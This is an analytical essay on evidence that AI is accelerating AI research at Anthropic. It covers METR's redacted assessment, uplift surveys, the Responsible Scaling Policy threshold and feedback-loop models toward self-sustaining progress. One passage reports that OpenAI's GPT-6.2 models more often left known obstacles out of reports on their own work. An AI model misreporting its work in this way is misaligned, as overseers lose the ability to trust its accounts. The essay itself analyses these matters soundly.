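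Part of the argument that AI is causing the speed-up is that it has lasted. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR found these factors could not explain why it continued. A single breakthrough can raise scores sharply, but a steeper trend needs continuing improvements. This argument would be more convincing with several years of data, since a few unrelated advances could keep the pace high for one year.

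Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few contributions entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this might soon change. In informal polls, employees also reported large productivity gains, which METR treats as very weak evidence. METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in its current view.

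METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. Most of the reasoning behind the figure of 80% is missing from the public version. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers of the full report might therefore be better informed but still uncertain.

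McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as a reason for the redactions, along with the risk of speeding up competitors. In the same statement, published by ETV Bharat, he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. His agreement supports METR's conclusions less than an outside check would, because it is based on the same data.

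Some evidence suggests that METR did not simply find what it expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026.

### How robust the doubling is

The 1.9x estimate depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic finished training three of them, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz says that with only public models, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to believe.

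Anthropic's earlier analysis suggested a one-time jump. The company fitted a trend of about 13.6 AECI points a year to the scores of its leading models before Mythos. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, but Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. However, Opus 4.7 may have come too soon to benefit much from Mythos's help with research.

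Both explanations could also be partly right. The forum user dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits METR's data quite well. The jump might reflect a move to a larger class of model. Todd guesses, from prices alone, that Mythos is five times larger than its predecessor. At the slopes given earlier, five times more training compute would add 6 to 10 ECI points, enough to explain a gain of 5.8 points. If so, progress has accelerated by less than 1.9x, and part of last year's gain will not recur every year.

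Other choices in the analysis affect the estimate even more. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x, almost a tripling of the pace of progress, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower because it covers only the statistical error within one method, not the choice between methods.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny describes METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its later rise was a correction and 1.9x is too high. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then overstate their real capabilities and make Anthropic's progress look less exceptional, and 1.4x would be too low.

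The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR recognises that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and a company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its competitors already use. If Anthropic's normal pace had been 17 points a year instead of 15, the same recent growth would be an acceleration of 1.7x. With a baseline of 20 points a year, it would be 1.45x.

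The index also concentrates on tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so scores can rise faster than performance on poorly defined work. If OpenAI's slow progress on real research tasks were typical of the industry, METR's figure would overstate general progress at Anthropic as well. METR also warns that its figure could be too low, because AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, some growth rates appear to have risen further recently, and continuing automation could speed up research again.

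These objections mostly lower the estimate of the acceleration without reducing it to zero. A factor between about 1.4 and 2 is easier to defend than an exact doubling, and it applies to one company's performance on checkable tasks. A year is also too short to show whether this was a one-off speed-up or the pace is still rising.

### Anthropic's estimates and threshold

Anthropic had published several estimates before METR's report. Anthropic's estimates and METR's are not independent, because nearly all of them use Anthropic's data and several use the same index.

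| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | less than 2x |
| Anthropic's August risk report, private version | just below 2x |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97x |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7x |
| METR, Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9x (1.5–2.8x) |
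| METR, models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x (1.3–3x) |

The figures in Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' capabilities and risks, do not show a rise from 1.5x to 1.9x within a few weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the figure for Opus 5.5 is a minimum, and METR's estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

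The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold if two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
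- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but the public wording suggested that the threshold was still some distance away.

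METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR had reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and criticised the company's survey of model use as poor evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, imprecise questions and the way the company had framed it. METR had much better evidence in the autumn, though little of it is public.

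In early November, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's judgement supports her on the second condition, which requires only a plausible cause, so the 80% figure does not have to be accurate. It is less clear whether Anthropic meets the first condition. The AECI estimate of 1.9x is slightly below two, and METR's overall judgement is about two. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, which could be higher than Anthropic's average pace in 2024 and 2025. But the policy also counts acceleration the company expects, so a measured 1.9x would be enough if Anthropic expected the pace to rise a little further.

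McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of the pace of its progress, including how it compares with the threshold.

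## How strong the feedback is now

METR based its judgement that AI causes most of Anthropic's speed-up largely on evidence that the company redacted. Outsiders can also estimate the strength of the feedback from public data. Such an estimate starts with research uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the work researchers get done. With an uplift of 2x, a researcher does in one day what used to take two.

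### How much AI speeds up researchers

The best-designed study is also the oldest. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 programming tasks, randomly assigning each task to allow or forbid AI use. When allowed to use AI, the developers took 19% longer, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR later put the error in their estimate at 40 percentage points.

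That slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the error is still a reason for caution, because most later evidence is people's own estimates of their productivity. METR ran another trial in late 2025. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa, developers now preferred working with AI so strongly that a randomised trial could no longer measure AI's effect. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, the trial is left with those who gain least and underestimates the benefit.

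The next best evidence is what researchers actually produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimated what this means for research as a whole, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, output then rises with the square root of the amount of code:

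8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would move their time to the other work, so AI would have to make coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time this frees would give an uplift of 2.75x. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would code almost all day, AI would need to make coding only 4.2 times as fast for the same increase in code, and the uplift would be 3.07x.

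The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was 30% instead of half, the uplift is 1.9x, and if it was 70%, the uplift is 4.3x. Kwa also considered that AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. The uplift is about 1.8x to 2.1x after correcting for this and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write programs that contribute little and that they would not have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x, though some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

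METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, for example, but the dashboard may not matter much. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

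Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In a Slack poll of 130 people in March 2026, the median reported gain was 4x. According to The Indian Express, by October users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR puts little weight on these polls, Infobae reports, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

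The table ranks the evidence from the strongest design to the weakest.

| Evidence | Period | Method | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | Early 2025 | Random assignment of tasks | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic | April–June 2026 | Amount of code and an economic model | About 2.5x |
| METR's survey | February–April 2026 | Detailed questions to 349 people | 1.4–2x in value |
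| Anthropic's poll | March 2026 | Slack poll of 130 people | 4x |
| Anthropic's polls | October 2026 | Informal Slack polls | About 12x |

Weaker methods mostly give higher estimates, but the highest estimate also comes from the newest models, so part of the difference may be real. For mid-2026, an uplift of 2x to 3x at Anthropic is easier to defend than 4x. There is no good evidence yet for the autumn models.

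### What AI does in the research

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures Claude's role in the company's AI research. In a September 2026 post, the company said that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Naam, the accompanying chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

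The index measures who does what, so it can't be converted directly into uplift. If the 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would get 1.35 times as much done. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people still lead. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection extends more than a year ahead from a few months of data, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

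Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for models released in 2025. This is some evidence that AI judgement is improving along with coding.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents' success rate without help on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

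OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The staff answer implies that 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7x. If the uplift were 12x, the agents would be worth 92% of the staff. People may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even in a survey, and OpenAI's agents may differ from Anthropic's best internal model, but the gap is another reason to doubt the 12x figure.

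According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in its system card. It is the first model with that rating that the company has released to outsiders. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the threshold. The rating determines which safeguards OpenAI applies and does not quantify uplift. OpenAI also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, so researchers may have to spend more time checking their work.

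### From uplift to loop strength

A large uplift does not by itself mean that AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. For that, the three factors in Cunningham and colleagues' condition must multiply to more than 1, and the least known of them is how much each further gain in capability raises research effort. With their return to research of 1 and their slope of 6.5 ECI points per factor of e in effective compute, that factor must exceed

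1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

so each ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no uplift when Sonnet came out in February 2025, and take the 4x from Anthropic's March poll as the uplift since then. Spread evenly over 16 points, this gives

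4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. The loop then has a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely too high. Research also needs compute for experiments, so quadrupling researchers' work does not quadruple research effort. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, while the share of salaries in development costs suggests a weight of one third for labour. The table shows how strong the loop is for different weights and different amounts of uplift gained over the same 16 points.

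| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Labour is all of research effort | Labour has a weight of 0.55 | Labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 4x | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 12x | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Even a 12x uplift would barely reach the threshold, and only in the first column. The staff who reported 12x were using a newer model than Opus 4.8, so their uplift built up over more than 16 points, and the true values in that row are lower.

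A second method starts from spending. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. The gain in total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI for research. For the gain to reach 15% per point, that share would have to be at least half.

Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but it is rising quickly. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, although a company's own costs are lower than its list prices. The loop may therefore be getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, even if its average strength since early 2025 was low.

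The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The next table keeps research effort growing 3x a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6x | 1.6 | 9% | 0.92 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

If efficiency grows 10x a year, the 9% estimate is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The minimum growth needed is about 7x a year, well within the range of published estimates.

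However, the bottom row combines a recent estimate of efficiency with an older one of effort. If research effort has also sped up, for example to 5x a year, the gain needed per point goes back up to 11%. Giving labour a weight of 0.55 reduces the strength of the bottom row's loop from 1.18 to 0.65. Using the lower slope between compute and the ECI found within generations of LLaMA models, 3.9 points per factor of e, reduces it from 1.18 to 0.71. The loop reaches the threshold only if several uncertain numbers are all near their favourable end.

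Cunningham and colleagues published this calibration in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Kwa's estimate and METR's survey are older still.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. In the first of the two tables above, an uplift of 2x to 4x gives almost exactly this range if labour has a weight of one third. Naam's estimate is therefore not extreme, but it requires that compute seriously constrains research and that the return to research is near 1.

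Naam's main evidence is that AI can complete only short research tasks alone. In OpenAI's data for January to July, agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam updated the comparison with newer data after METR's assessment. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's time horizon and the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long.

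Choosing 80% makes progress at OpenAI look slower than it was. Roughly fitting an S-curve like METR's to the success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives the following lengths.

| Success rate | Task length in March 2026 | Task length in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The length of tasks that agents could complete 50% of the time doubled about every five months, but the length they could complete 80% of the time hardly changed. This is because agents got much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. Naam is right that this is a serious obstacle to full automation, since a project with many steps fails if too many of the steps fail. But it is weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is now, because researchers can check and correct an agent's work, which is mostly how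 AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

Naam expects AI to become superhuman in mathematics, parts of programming and other fields where a computer can check the answers. He doubts that this will lead to runaway progress in general ability without a major conceptual breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that AI research agents that optimise algorithms alone may quickly run into diminishing returns.

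### Cotra's case for a tenfold uplift

Writing the day after METR's report, Cotra worked in the opposite direction, starting from the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic and asking how much help researchers must be getting from AI to achieve it.

Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, so methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If methods accounted for half to two thirds of earlier progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figure and about AI's share of the speed-up.

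Better methods in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so producing 2 to 3 times as much output takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, it takes 3.5 to 7.4 times as much labour, and with a weight of one third, 8 to 27 times as much.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10x for this reason, while stressing that it could be much higher or lower. The adjustment could be large. Suppose efficiency normally triples every year but has grown at twice that rate for six months. Methods are then 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been. With a return to research of 1, continuing at the doubled rate takes 2 × 1.7, or about 3.5, times the usual research effort, which requires an uplift of 12x. If efficiency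 has instead grown at three times the usual rate for those six months, continuing at that rate requires an uplift of 81x.

An uplift of only 10x would therefore suggest that the difficulty of finding ideas is rising more slowly than a return of 1 implies, or that causes other than AI contributed more. Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic employees report. The agreement adds little evidence, because the polls are weak and her estimate can vary widely.

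She describes a 10x uplift as giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. This is more useful than having ten times the staff, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done. If AI keeps improving, she expects researchers to speed up further, and a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. In the past year, Anthropic made as much progress as would have taken two years at the old pace. If each further two years' worth of progress takes half as long as the last, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole infinite series takes one year.

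### The premise on which they disagree

A doubled pace is compatible with a loop well below the threshold. Suppose that human labour, compute and other outside inputs keep growing at their usual rates, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. Progress from those inputs improves AI, which adds half as much progress again, which adds half of that, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

When feedback strength is below 1, progress settles at 1/(1 − strength) times the pace it would have without feedback. That is 2.3 times the pace with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56, but only 1.1 to 1.25 times with Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2. At a strength of 1 or more, the effects of feedback add up without limit and progress keeps accelerating.

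METR's assessment is therefore evidence against the lower end of Naam's range. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A loop strength of 0.38 would maintain that pace, and the loop would have to be 2.6 times as strong to sustain acceleration, rather than 5 to 10 times.

Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If AI caused only half of it, the feedback strength needed would be 0.24, close to his range.

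But a loop above the threshold would also double the pace before raising it further. Cotra and Naam disagree about whether each further gain in capability will raise research output by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra treats this as a reasonable default, while Naam expects diminishing returns. Cotra's figure of a tenfold uplift, even if correct, doesn't settle this disagreement, because it describes how much AI helps now and not how quickly that help is increasing.

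According to the available figures, uplift is growing more slowly than Cotra's extrapolation requires. If the return to research is 1, research effort has to double every 4.5 ECI points. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, so effort has to double every eight weeks. If labour and compute also matter equally, uplift has to double every four weeks, or every eight to nine weeks if the return is 2.1. In the staff polls, uplift tripled between March and October, so it doubled every four to five months.

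A growth rate estimated from these polls is unreliable because different people answered about different models. Uplift could also rise faster once AI takes over the steps that still need a person. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to measure the benefit of extra capability directly through randomised trials, for example by giving some research teams a new model before others. A gain in research output of more than 15% per ECI point would support Cotra even if the return to research is only 1, and a gain of 2 or 3% would support Naam even if the return is 2.
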